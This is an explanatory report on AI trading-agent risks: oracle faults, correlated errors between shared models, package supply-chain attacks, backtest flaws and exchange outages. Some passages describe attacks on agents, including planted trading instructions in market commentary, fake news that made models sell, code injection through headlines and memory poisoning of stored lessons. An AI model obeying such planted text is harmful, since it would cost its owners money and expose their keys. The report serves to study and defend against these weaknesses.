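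Another defence is to cap how fast the reported price may rise, and this too can go wrong. Aave, a large crypto lender, uses such a cap for wstETH, a token that represents ether (a cryptocurrency) locked up to earn rewards. The token's value in ether should rise slowly, so the cap works roughly like this:

highest accepted rate = stored rate × (1 + allowed growth per day × days since the stored date)

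If the stored rate is too low for its date, the cap is also too low and holds the price below its true value. This happened on March 10, 2026, after an automated update, according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026). Nobody had manipulated the market. The fault was in a safeguard that, as Live Bitcoin News notes, was meant to prevent manipulation.

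The reported price was only about 2.85% too low, according to LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, but many borrowers had little margin. For example, a borrower who owes $93 against tokens worth $100 is safe under a rule that forces a sale once the debt exceeds 95% of the tokens' value. At the wrong price, the tokens count as $97.15, so the debt is 95.7% of their value and the program sells them. Aave's program forced about $26 million in sales across 34 accounts. The borrowers lost much less than that, because most of the proceeds went to repay their debts. The buyers made an undeserved gain of about $700,000, and the companies involved promised to reimburse the borrowers in full. Chaos Labs, which ran the oracle, accepted responsibility in its own *Post-Mortem*.

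### Checking live data, step by step

Ordinary code can check incoming data before a model sees it. The first check is *authentication*, which establishes who sent a message. The sender uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the message, and the recipient verifies it with a matching public key. If anyone changes even one digit, the verification fails. This stops forgery in transit, but it would not have caught NYSE's faulty odd-lot data, nor would it catch a message from a hijacked account.

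Next, the code checks sequence numbers. If message 5,001 arrives straight after message 4,999, message 5,000 is missing. If the missing message withdrew the bid for 500 shares at $9.90 in the small company's order book, the agent's copy would still show that bid, and the agent would overestimate the price it could get for its shares. The agent should request the missing message and, if that fails, stop trading on its copy until it has downloaded a fresh one.

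Timestamps show how old a price is, as long as the clocks agree. If the agent's clock is two seconds slow, a price that is two seconds old looks new. Firms with computers in Nasdaq's data centre can set their clocks by satellite (Nasdaq, 2026). The agent refuses to use prices older than a maximum age, called the *staleness limit*. The right limit depends on the strategy, and the agent should check the price's age again just before sending an order, since a slow model can take minutes to decide.

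If no new prices arrive, the feed may have failed, or it may just be that nobody is trading. Regular test messages let a subscriber tell which, because if they stop, the line is down. OPRA, which runs the US options feed, planned to send such a message every ten seconds at the start of the day in a test of its new set-up in 2026.

A *plausibility band* flags any price too far from recent ones. A band of 20% would have caught Berkshire's 99% fall, but not Aave's 2.85% error. The band also needs a reliable starting price. NYSE once failed to hold opening auctions for some shares, so the official bands were based on the day's first trades, which no band had limited, according to an NYSE statement published by Markets Media.

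An implausible price can also be real. Emulex shares did trade at $43, and an agent that ignored every price outside its band would have kept valuing them at about $104. It is safer to pause when a price is unusual and check it against another source.

That final check is corroboration. Suppose an agent takes prices from three feeds and accepts whatever at least two of them report. Each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. The vote can fail only if exactly two feeds are wrong or all three are:

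3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

That is about 0.03%, or one time in 3,400. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that wrong feeds all show the same wrong price, which would rarely happen if their faults were unrelated.

Now suppose two of the three feeds resell data from the same source. Together they can always outvote the third, so the vote is wrong whenever their source is wrong, which is 1% of the time, the same as for a single feed. Nasdaq's A, B and Chicago copies have this weakness, since two of them come from one building. Errors also stop being independent if an attacker corrupts two separate feeds at once, though that is harder than corrupting one.

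The agent should count the independent sources of a news report, not the outlets that repeat it, and usually has to wait for a second source before trading. For example, selling at once on a false report might lose 10% because the share recovers, while waiting five minutes on a true report might lose an extra 2%. If *p* is the chance that the report is false, waiting is better when 10*p* > 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one in six. An agent might reasonably act at once on a company's own filing but wait on a lone social-media post. Five minutes would have been enough for the AP tweet, but Nasdaq took 16 minutes to halt trading after the first Emulex headline.

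## Language models and forecasting models used by many traders

Two trading agents with separate, accurate data feeds can still make the same mistake if both use the same model to interpret the data. Their owners may work for rival firms and not know that the agents share a model.

### How separate owners end up with the same model

The simplest way to share a model is to rent it through a commercial interface. The supplier runs the model on its own computers, and each customer's agent sends a prompt and gets an answer. Everyone on the same version uses the same *weights*, the numbers set during training that the model uses to compute its answers. Customers also share the supplier's updates and outages. Each customer writes their own prompt, though the supplier may add instructions or filters that apply to everyone.

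Some developers publish their models' weights instead. A trading system's owner who downloads a model and runs it privately doesn't depend on a supplier staying online, and can choose when to update. But every copy of the model has the same weights, so similar prompts still produce similar answers. An attacker can also download the model and practise attacks on it in private.

A popular agent design gives many traders the same prompts as well as the same model. Someone who installs TradingAgents gets its analyst agents, its risk team and its default model, which is now GPT-6 Sol, according to Wang and Saxena. If two users keep the default settings and follow the same shares, their agents are nearly identical.

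Conventional forecasters can share a *pretrained time-series model*, which has learned from so many kinds of numerical data that it can forecast a new series without further training. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these models, including TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, and found that they shared weaknesses when someone altered their inputs. Owners have no prompt to personalise, so two who enter the same price history with the same settings should get almost the same forecast.

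| Route | Weights | Prompts | Updates | Outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial interface | Same within a version | Usually different | Supplier decides | Shared |
| Open weights, run privately | Same within a version | Usually different | Each owner decides | Separate |
| Popular agent design | Same if owners keep the default model | Same unless owners edit them | Each owner decides when to update the code | Shared if the design calls a rented model |
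| Pretrained time-series model, run privately | Same within a version | None | Each owner decides | Separate |

Traders can also share models indirectly through helper agents, which is harder to notice. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026), the trading managers ran on four model families, but they all delegated research to helper agents that ran on the same few models. GPT-5.5 alone accounted for about 60% of the helpers' 35,641 recorded turns. A review of only the managers' models would have missed this overlap.

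### The models behind 15 academic designs

Wang and Saxena checked which language model each of their 15 academic trading designs used. Where a paper tried several models, they counted the most capable. Twelve designs used GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, and ten of those used plain GPT-4. Only two designs used models with open weights, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The other 13 depended on commercial interfaces.

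Four of the seven open-source designs have since added settings for newer models, such as the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 families. The count of 12 therefore describes what researchers wrote about and is a poor guide to what agents use today, but it does show how readily independent teams choose the same strong model. Default settings can also lead many users to the same model, because the maintainers of a popular design can move many of its users to a new model by changing one setting.

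### How closely models agree

Errors shared between models are the danger, and some studies measure them better than others. Agreement is not harmful in itself, since two models that forecast correctly will agree.

McClellan (2025), in *AI and Financial Fragility*, used eight models from the United States, Canada, France and China to forecast the prices of nine shares and two index funds over periods from a day to a year. Each prompt gave the previous price and four economic indicators. The median covariance was positive for every pair of models, so their forecasts tended to move in the same direction. The average correlation was lowest between Claude and Mistral, at 0.27, while the median correlation between DeepSeek and GPT was 1.0. The models' one-day forecasts agreed most, and Mistral's quarterly forecasts tended to disagree with those of all the other models.

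McClellan did not measure accuracy, so the correlations could reflect shared skill or shared errors. The models also started from the same previous price, which probably raised the correlations. Since the forecast dates were in the past, some models' training data may have included the real prices.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the correlation between the errors of copies of the same model. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weights model, bet in a simulated prediction market on 50 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The correlation was 0.70, so by the effective-number formula the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy working alone (70.2%), and a market of 40 copies did not do noticeably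 better.

The figure of 1.4 applies to copies of one small model answering questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that such questions may inflate the correlation. Errors about share prices could be less similar.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied how seven models traded in 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between price and fair value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. For each model, they estimated how strongly it traded to close the price gap and subtracted that part from its trades. The remainder was correlated across models, so averaging any number of such models could reduce its variance only by about half, from 0.021 to 0.010. Not all of the remainder is error, because trading on a trend or an analyst's view can be sensible.

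They also ran a simulated market in which every agent read the same eight comments, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. When language models did all the trading, the average gap between the price and the true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. Without the misleading comments, the language models kept the price closer to its true value than random traders did.

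Each of these simulations used one model family trading a single asset, and the commentary test had only three runs for each setting. The misleading comments also included directions to trade on the lower value, so they were closer to planted instructions than to ordinary bad news.

Agents with the same language model and the same news can make the same trade without seeing each other's trades, so a low rate of herding, or copying other traders, does not rule out matching trades. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. None of the studies in the survey measured herding among agents in live trading.

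### Whether another supplier brings independence

Using different models makes forecasting errors less correlated. Begin and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from four different families. Ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters at a correlation of 0.40, compared with 1.4 at 0.68.

Still, 0.40 is a lot of shared error for models from separate companies. One likely reason is that the companies train on much of the same public text. They also use similar methods, and most include some form of preference training, in which a model learns to favour the answers that people rate highly. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3, an openly documented model, before and after this step. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the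 large one. This is good evidence that preference training makes copies of one model more alike. Ross and colleagues suggest that it might also make different companies' models alike, but the Tulu 3 comparison does not show this.

Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models acted more alike. Across 21 pairs of models, a pair's average score on a general ability test strongly predicted how closely their trades matched. Whether the two models came from the same company made no detectable difference. But at most four pairs could have shared a supplier, because the list has only two models from each of four companies, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Weak models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with other models. McClellan similarly found that the least correlated models did worse on a mathematics test, and attributed their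 apparent independence to poor accuracy.

An owner could therefore gain independence by switching to a worse model, but that is rarely worthwhile. Switching between two leading models may add much less independence. In Wang and Saxena's test, the three models that sold in response to the fake Emulex press release (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) came from different companies, so a majority vote among them would also have been to sell.

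Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), like the FSB, treat reliance on a few suppliers and similarity between models as separate risks. Even if a market had ten equally popular suppliers, their models could all be similar.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, estimates how much a wider choice of suppliers could achieve. For a very large number of agents:

effective number = 1 / ((1 − *h*) × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *H*))

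*H* is the chance that two randomly chosen agents use the same supplier. *c* is the share of the variation between models' views that is common to all suppliers, and *h* is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's own circumstances. Kohli uses *c* = 0.48, *h* = 0.4 and *H* = 0.66, the last based on a September 2026 estimate that one supplier had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use. These values give an effective number of 2.0. If every agent had a different supplier, *H* would be zero and the effective number would rise only to 3.5.

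Personal differences can matter more. If *h* were 0.8 instead of 0.4, the effective number would be about 6 even at today's concentration. However, these results depend on uncertain inputs. Chatbot use is a rough stand-in for trading, and nobody has established how much real clients' circumstances change their agents' decisions.

### Updates and outages

Suppliers often offer a model under both a general name, which points to the latest version, and a dated name, which stays fixed. An agent that uses the general name can therefore change overnight. Suppose the old version usually holds a stock after a profit warning and the new one usually sells it. Every agent that uses the general name then switches from holding to selling on the same day, and its owner's past tests were run on a model it no longer uses. If the new version is wrong, the update is a common-mode failure, or what Nagaraj and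 Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, call a "common shock".

The usual defence is *pinning*, which means staying on one dated version of a model. Pinning prevents silent changes, but it doesn't prevent outages or fix the version's known weaknesses. Suppliers also retire old versions, so owners who pinned the same one may all have to move by the same deadline, but an owner who runs a model with open weights can keep a version indefinitely.

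Before switching to a new version of a model, an owner can replay a few hundred past decisions through both versions and look at every case where the results differ. Moving a small part of the money to the new version first is then safer than moving it all at once. McClellan recommends measuring the correlation between models again after each update, and notes that some models are updated as many as 15 times a year.

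An owner can prepare for outages by keeping a second supplier ready. The second model needs its own tests, because it may respond differently to the same prompt or return an order in a format that the agent's code cannot read. It may also be slow when the owner needs it, because if the largest supplier fails, many of its customers will switch to the next largest within minutes.

### Making shared mistakes less likely

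An owner can combine several model families by letting them vote. If three models are each wrong in 10% of cases, independently of each other, the majority is wrong in only 2.8% of cases.

The effect of voting on the market is less clear. If every owner runs the same three-model vote, they are all wrong together in 2.8% of cases. If each owner instead picks one of the three models, each is wrong more often, but they are all wrong together in only 0.1% of cases. The market therefore benefits when owners choose different models, even though a vote protects each owner better. Ross and colleagues point out that each owner does best with the most capable model available, so owners have little reason to choose different ones.

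For a mix of models to offer protection, the trades must also come from a mix of models. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) describes a simulated market of 15 agents, five each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, in which the text shown to the agents changed which families chose to trade. A mix gives no protection against a headline that prompts only one family to trade.

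Using a variety of suppliers limits the damage when one is compromised. In Kohli's simulation, a compromised supplier had about 5.7 times as large an effect at today's level of concentration as in a diversified market, although changing the mix of suppliers barely altered market-wide selling.

Varying the prompts is cheaper than adding models and did almost as well in experiments by Begin and colleagues, who gave ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert. They also tried varying the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's answers are.

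| Ten agents | Error correlation | Effective number | Market accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt | 0.60 | 1.6 | 70.4% |
| Same model, varied temperature | 0.45 | 2.0 | 66.0% |
| Same model, varied roles | 0.44 | 2.1 | 73.2% |
| Different models | 0.40 | 2.2 | – |

The last row has no market accuracy because its models answered alone. The differences in accuracy are within the margin of error, but varied roles reduce correlation enough to be worth trying. They would do little against a false headline that is convincing in every role.

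Varying when agents trade spreads out their orders but does not make their decisions more independent. If a thousand agents consult their models at 9:30 and all decide to sell because of a news report, their orders arrive together. If each waits a random time of up to half an hour, buyers have time to return, and a correction may arrive before most agents have traded. If the report is true, the delay costs the agents money.

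A fallback that is not a language model avoids some shared faults, but it cannot do the same job. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) compares several ways of predicting the next day's returns from news. The predictive effect of a score based on counting positive and negative words was about a sixth of that of LLaMA-3's score, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A sensible fallback therefore stops reading the news, opens no new positions, cancels unfilled orders and leaves existing stop-loss orders with the broker. An owner can test it by cutting off the agent's access to the language model while the agent trades with simulated money.

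The fallback can also become a common-mode failure. If thousands of agents respond to a model outage by selling everything, the outage turns into a crash. A fallback that uses a different technology is not automatically safer. *Ex Machina*, a working paper, compares two kinds of simulated investor deciding when to withdraw money from a fund. Investors based on a simple form of reinforcement learning tended to withdraw too early, which made the fund more fragile, while those based on language models stayed closer to the theoretical prediction.

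Before relying on any of this diversity, an owner should measure it. Take 100 past cases in which the right decision is now clear, and run two models on all of them with the prompts they would use in trading. Suppose each is wrong in 20 cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 4 cases (20% of 20%). If both are wrong in 12, the correlation is:

(0.12 − 0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.5

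The two models are then equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones under the effective-number formula. A correlation estimated from only 100 cases could easily be off by 0.15, so more cases are better.

The owner should then repeat the test with false headlines and manipulated data, because models that make different errors on ordinary days may still fail together under attack. Wang and Saxena propose measuring how often the same attack succeeds against both models in a pair. If attacks that work on one model nearly always work on the other, the second model adds cost and delay but almost no protection.

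## Software libraries, historical datasets and simulators

The owner of a trading agent writes a small part of its code and installs the rest as *packages*. These are ready-made software that strangers wrote and published in public collections such as the Python Package Index (PyPI) and npm, its counterpart for JavaScript. The owner then tests the agent on price histories that other people collected, often in a simulator that other people wrote.

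### How one package reaches many traders

Installers automatically fetch any other packages that a package requires, so an owner who asks for one may receive dozens. A trader can easily depend on LiteLLM, for example, without having heard of it. LiteLLM lets a program call more than 100 language models through one interface. PyPI's *TradingAgents* page, which describes a packaged agent template that may not be the original project's own release, lists it as one way to connect a model. According to besthub.dev's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*, 2,337 packages on PyPI require LiteLLM directly. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* puts LiteLLM's downloads at over 95 million a month.

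Model files spread in much the same way. Thousands of traders may download one pretrained forecaster, and some file formats can carry ordinary code along with the weights, which runs as soon as someone loads the file. (The weights themselves can also hide a bad behaviour, which a scan for malicious code won't find.)

Flaws in agent templates are harder to patch than flaws in installed packages. A user can fix a package by updating it, but someone who has copied and changed a template has to hear about the fix and apply it by hand. A flaw may therefore survive in the copies long after the original project has corrected it.

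### Packages that attackers compromised

Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026. The second attack began on May 27, when LiteLLM's developers accidentally published a file containing the master key to one of their internal tools. According to Mateo Wang's *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026), they soon removed the file but forgot to cancel the key. On October 10 an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a token (a kind of password for programs) that gave full control of the project's code on GitHub. The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens.

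Normally, an authorised engineer starts a LiteLLM release, and a special account locked to a device in the company's office approves it. That week, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could release a new version. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The malicious version of LiteLLM reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on October 21 and stayed there for an hour and three-quarters. Ready-to-run copies of the software remained available elsewhere for almost an hour longer. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that the malware used Python's start-up hooks, which run code every time Python starts. An infected computer therefore ran the malware even when its owner used a Python program unrelated to LiteLLM.

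*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the malicious version was downloaded about 49,000 times. The number of victims is probably smaller, since automated systems often install the same package many times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26. LiteLLM advised users to replace every password and key that an infected computer could reach, which would include a trader's brokerage account key.

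The first attack, on March 24, used a publishing token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). The malware stole data including cloud credentials, database passwords and crypto wallets. Accounts differ on how long the package was exposed. besthub.dev reports 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while the security consultancy lilMONSTER, relaying PyPI's figures, says PyPI took 2 hours and 32 minutes to quarantine the package. The longer figure is more likely to be right because it comes from PyPI, which removed the package.

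A bug in the March malware helped to expose it. Each copy of Python that the malware launched started another, until about 11,000 copies had used up a computer's memory and an engineer investigated the crash. An attack that didn't crash the computer could have lasted longer.

Another attack targeted traders directly, through packages that the cryptocurrency exchange dYdX publishes for placing orders and signing transactions. *Malicious packages for dYdX cryptocurrency exchange empties user wallets* notes that trading bots and automated strategies use these packages. In January 2026 security researchers told dYdX that someone had published malicious versions on both PyPI and npm. Both stole seed phrases, the lists of words that unlock crypto wallets, and the Python version also let the attacker run commands on the victim's computer, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attacker had used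 a hijacked PyPI account, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. Neither The Hacker News nor OSV reports how long the malicious versions were available or how much was stolen. The code on dYdX's GitHub pages was clean, so a trader who inspected it there would have found nothing wrong.

Large companies' packages are vulnerable too. In November, attackers hijacked Microsoft's official Python package for building AI agents and published two malicious versions in about half an hour (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*).

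### What an audit found in seven trading agents

Borrowed code can be unsafe even if nobody has tampered with it. Wang and Saxena checked the seven open-source designs from their survey against nine criteria for robustness and security. They fixed one version of each design's code, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 examined it three times, citing a file and line for every judgement. A separate program searched the code for patterns such as calls to a broker. Where the three runs disagreed, a further reading of the cited lines decided the judgement.

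The runs agreed on 56 of the 63 ratings. This shows that the method is repeatable, but it is weaker evidence that the method is accurate, because all three runs used the same model. The model had also seen the researchers' ratings of the published papers, which may have influenced it. The most concrete findings are easier to trust because anyone can look up the lines of code.

Two of the designs, ContestTrade and FinRobot, run model-written code on the owner's computer without a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. ContestTrade's default stock-selection tool extracts Python code from the language model's reply and executes it. The same model reads news and social media, so an attacker who plants the right text in a headline could get their own code to run on the trader's machine and steal the same kinds of keys as the LiteLLM malware did.

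FinRobot and FinAgent also leak keys without an attacker's help. If FinRobot fails to download a company filing, one of its tools gives the language model an error message containing the requested web address, which includes the owner's access token. If the owner rents the model, the company that supplies it also receives the token. FinAgent prints its market-data key to the screen, where logging software may record it.

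Four designs save memories to disk and later reuse them without checking their contents. FinMem and FinAgent use Python's *pickle* format, which can run code when a program loads the file, so someone who can alter a memory file can take over the agent. TradingAgents keeps a plain-text log of past decisions and the lessons from them. A marker separates the entries, but the model can write that marker itself, so planted text could lead the model to add a fake past trade with a false lesson that influences later decisions.

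None of the seven systems enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the model, although three include or describe a stop-loss. TradingAgents has a stop-loss field in its report, but the model fills it in and nothing acts on it. FinAgent has a stop-loss strategy that the program never runs. QuantAgent's paper describes both a stop-loss and an agent that manages risk, but the released code contains neither.

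The code scored better than the paper on 21 of the 63 ratings, worse on three and the same on 39. The better scores are not very reassuring, because ten of them reflect only that no release can place orders until its user adds code to do so.

### How backtests mislead

Before trading with real money, most owners run a *backtest*, which replays a strategy on past data. The program moves through the data one day or one second at a time, gives the strategy only the information available by then, records its trades and adds up the profit. If a popular dataset or backtesting package makes a bad strategy look good, many owners may adopt that strategy and lose money at the same time.

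*Look-ahead* occurs when a test uses information from the future. Suppose a company's quarter ends on March 31 and the company publishes its profit on April 28. If the dataset lists the profit under March 31, the strategy can buy on April 1 using a figure that was not public until April 28.

Language models add a form of look-ahead that is harder to remove, because they may remember the test period from their training data. Wang and Saxena showed Gemini 3.5 Flash the false 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House. When the tweet named Barack Obama, the model sold in only 28% of decisions, and 98 of its other 116 replies identified the hack or called the tweet a hoax. When "the President" replaced his name, the model sold in 96% of decisions. A backtest on the original tweet would have greatly overstated the model's ability to spot hoaxes.

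*Survivorship bias* comes from datasets that leave out companies that failed. Suppose 100 companies start the year at the same value, ten go bankrupt and the other 90 rise by 10%. An investor who put the same amount into each company loses 1%, but a dataset that contains only the surviving companies shows a gain of 10%.

Backtests can also fill orders that would have gone unfilled. Suppose a limit order to buy at $9.98 is placed behind other buyers' orders for 300 shares at the same price. If the history shows a sale at $9.98, a simple program counts the order as filled, but the first 300 shares sold would have gone to the buyers ahead of it. Many datasets record only the total number of shares at each price, so they can't show whether the order would have been filled. A real order in that position is also most likely to fill when many people are selling, which is often just before the price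 falls further.

The remaining error is to ignore trading costs and price impact. Suppose a strategy buys 600 shares of the small company whose order book appeared in the first section, and sells them the next day. The midpoint between the best buying and selling prices is $10.00 at first. By the next day, every price in the book is five cents higher, with the same number of shares at each. Each order costs $1 in commission. The result depends on how the backtest fills the orders:

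| How the backtest fills orders | Paid | Received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the midpoint, without commission | $6,000 | $6,030 | $30 profit |
| All at the best quoted price, with commission | $6,007 | $6,023 | $16 profit |
| Through the order book, with commission | $6,028 | $6,011 | $17 loss |

In the last row, the purchase uses up the 100 shares offered at $10.01 and the 300 at $10.02, so the last 200 cost $10.10 each. The sale the next day has the same problem in reverse, with the later shares selling at lower prices.

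With only 100 shares, the strategy makes $1 after commission, even through the order book. But six owners could each run the same backtest, see the $1 profit and trade 100 shares at the same moment. Together they would buy and sell the same 600 shares as before, pay six sets of commission and lose $27. The backtests, though accurate for a single trader, would miss this loss because each left out the other five.

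### Markets that react to the trader

Historical prices don't show how the market would have reacted to an order that was never placed, so market simulators try to create a market that does react. In ABIDES, a widely used open-source simulator, many simple trading programs send orders to a simulated exchange with an order book. Some trade at random, some buy when the price is below their estimate of the stock's value, and some follow trends. If the agent being tested sells 600 shares, the bids it fills leave the order book and the other programs react to the new price.

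Simulated traders react according to rules that the simulator's designers chose. Researchers usually judge realism by checking whether the simulated market has the same statistical patterns as a real one, such as large price moves that come in clusters. A simulator can pass this test and still be wrong about the effect of a large order, because real records don't show what would have happened if someone had sold more.

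Newer simulators learn from real order books. In *Probabilistic Limit Order Book Forecasting with Conditional Diffusion Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data for Bitcoin, Alphabet and Meta to generate the next state of the order book from recent ones. The model reproduced the main statistical patterns and was competitive with other models. Before training, they capped extreme price changes and order sizes because rare values can destabilise the process. This is reasonable for forecasting ordinary trading but makes the model a poor choice for testing how an agent behaves in a crash. All three assets are also heavily traded, so the results provide little evidence about small companies. Small errors can also build up in longer simulations because the model takes its own output as input.

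Researchers have often used FI-2010, a public dataset that covers ten days of trading in five Finnish shares, to test models that predict prices from order books. Prata, Masi and colleagues (2023) tested 15 such models on newer data from Nasdaq and found that all of them performed significantly worse. A high score on FI-2010 was therefore weak evidence that a model would work elsewhere, and owners who chose models by that score could all have seen them perform worse than expected at the same time.

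### Honest errors and tampering

All of these errors can arise by accident, but someone who tampered with a simulator or a dataset could also cause them deliberately and choose whom they affect. For example, an attacker could alter the price history of a thinly traded share so that buying it every Monday looks profitable. The attacker could then buy the share before agents adopt that strategy and sell it to them when they do.

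There is no well-known case of anyone tampering with a trading simulator for profit, probably in part because stealing keys makes money sooner. A tamperer has to wait for owners to run tests, believe the results and start trading. But tampering would also be harder to notice than stolen keys, because a strategy that fails after a good backtest looks like ordinary bad luck. The attacks on LiteLLM and dYdX show that attackers can manage the first step, which is getting malicious code into a package that many people install.

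### Protecting the software

The simplest defence is to pin packages as well as models, so that the installer uses only versions the owner has chosen. According to besthub.dev, 88% of the packages that required LiteLLM in March would have allowed the malicious version. The Korean summary *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) explains that in October the malware reached people who installed LiteLLM from PyPI without pinning it, or who ran copies labelled "latest" or "main-stable" while the malicious version was available.

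Recording only a library's version number doesn't guarantee that the same file will be installed each time. Until July 2026, someone with a project's publishing credentials could add a new file to an old PyPI release, and an installer might have chosen it. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, and knows of no attack that used this method, according to a PyPI post quoted by Willison (2026). An owner can prevent this for releases of any age by also recording each file's *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. The installer then rejects any file whose hash doesn't match a recorded one.

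Owners still have to update eventually. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook suggests companies wait seven days before making new versions available internally. This delay would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases in both attacks, but urgent security fixes need an exception. The delay works only if someone finds the malware within a week, and in March a bug in the malware made it easier to find.

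Digital signatures and provenance records are useful evidence of where a package came from and who released it, but they cannot show that it is safe. Mao and colleagues recommend provenance for an agent's tools, among other defences. Provenance records and signatures would expose a package built outside the official process, but LiteLLM's own release system built and signed the malicious October version. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes another malicious package with valid provenance.

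A *software bill of materials* lists every package in a system, including those that other packages depend on. It doesn't prevent attacks, but after one an owner can use it to check in seconds whether they have the affected version. Anyone who has that version should remove the malicious files before reinstalling, and then replace their keys.

Model weights and agent memories should be stored in formats that hold only data, such as safetensors for weights and JSON for memories. This stops a file from running code when it loads, although a memory can still contain a false lesson.

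Code written by a model belongs in a sandbox with no access to keys and, if possible, no internet connection. The brokerage account key is safer in a small separate program on another machine. That program accepts only simple orders, checks them against hard limits and sends those that pass to the broker. Malware in the agent could still request bad trades, but it could not steal the key or exceed the limits.

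### Protecting the tests

Historical data should record the period each figure describes and the day it became public, so that a backtest can use only figures that were public on the simulated day. The dataset should include failed companies up to their last day of trading, and its owner should keep a hash of the version used so that any later change can be detected. For a language model, the fairest test period starts after its training data ends. Changing names and dates in older news also helps, as the altered tweet showed.

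Testing a strategy that picks shares at random is an easy way to check the whole set-up. After costs, it should do slightly worse than buying and holding all the shares it can choose from. If it does much better, the data or the software contains an error.

Running the same strategy in a second simulator can reveal errors in the first if the two use different code and data. If both leave out failed companies, both will produce the same wrong result. If a strategy makes money in one simulator and loses it in the other, the owner should find out why before trading, and then start with an amount they can afford to lose. The owner can then compare the prices the agent pays in real trades with those in the backtest.

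## Exchanges, brokers and cloud services

An agent with good data, a sound model and clean software still needs other companies to carry out its orders. If one of them stops working, the agent may be unable to sell a falling position, and its owner often has no other provider to use.

### The route of an order

Suppose an agent decides to sell 600 shares. Its request reaches the broker's interface, where a server checks the agent's *credentials*, the key or token that proves it may use the account. The broker's *risk gateway* then checks that the account holds the shares and that the order's size and price are within limits. If so, the broker sends the order to an exchange, where a program called the *matching engine* pairs it with buyers' bids. A *clearing house* then takes over both sides of the trade, so the seller still gets paid if the buyer goes bankrupt. For US shares, the money and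 shares normally change hands on the next business day.

| Stage | What happens if it stops | Quick substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's interface | Agents cannot send or cancel orders | The broker's app or telephone desk, if they still work |
| Broker's login service or risk gateway | No customer's order reaches the market | A second broker, but only for new trades |
| Exchange, for most US shares | Trading stops on that exchange | Usually another exchange |
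| Exchange, for most futures | Trading in the contract stops | None, though a similar product may offset some of the risk |
| Clearing house | Nobody guarantees new trades | None |

A second broker cannot sell shares that the first one holds, and moving an account usually takes days. The owner can instead sell the same number of shares short at the second broker, so that gains on the short position offset any further losses on the shares. To do this, the owner must already have a funded account at the second broker and permission to sell short.

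Futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, are harder to trade elsewhere. A broker quoted in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) said that "there just aren't many alternative venues for the main products". Clearing is just as concentrated. CME Group runs four large US futures exchanges, and in 2025 its clearing house moved an average of about $6.7 billion a day from firms whose positions had lost value to those whose positions had gained, according to its annual report.

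### CME's ten-hour halt

CME's main matching engines run in a data centre in Aurora, Illinois. CME sold the building to CyrusOne in 2016 and has rented space there since.

According to a CyrusOne statement reported in Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), in late November 2025 staff and contractors at the site failed to follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, which overloaded the cooling system. CME added that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and caused several chillers to fail. The building never lost power, but the temperature inside passed 100°F (38°C).

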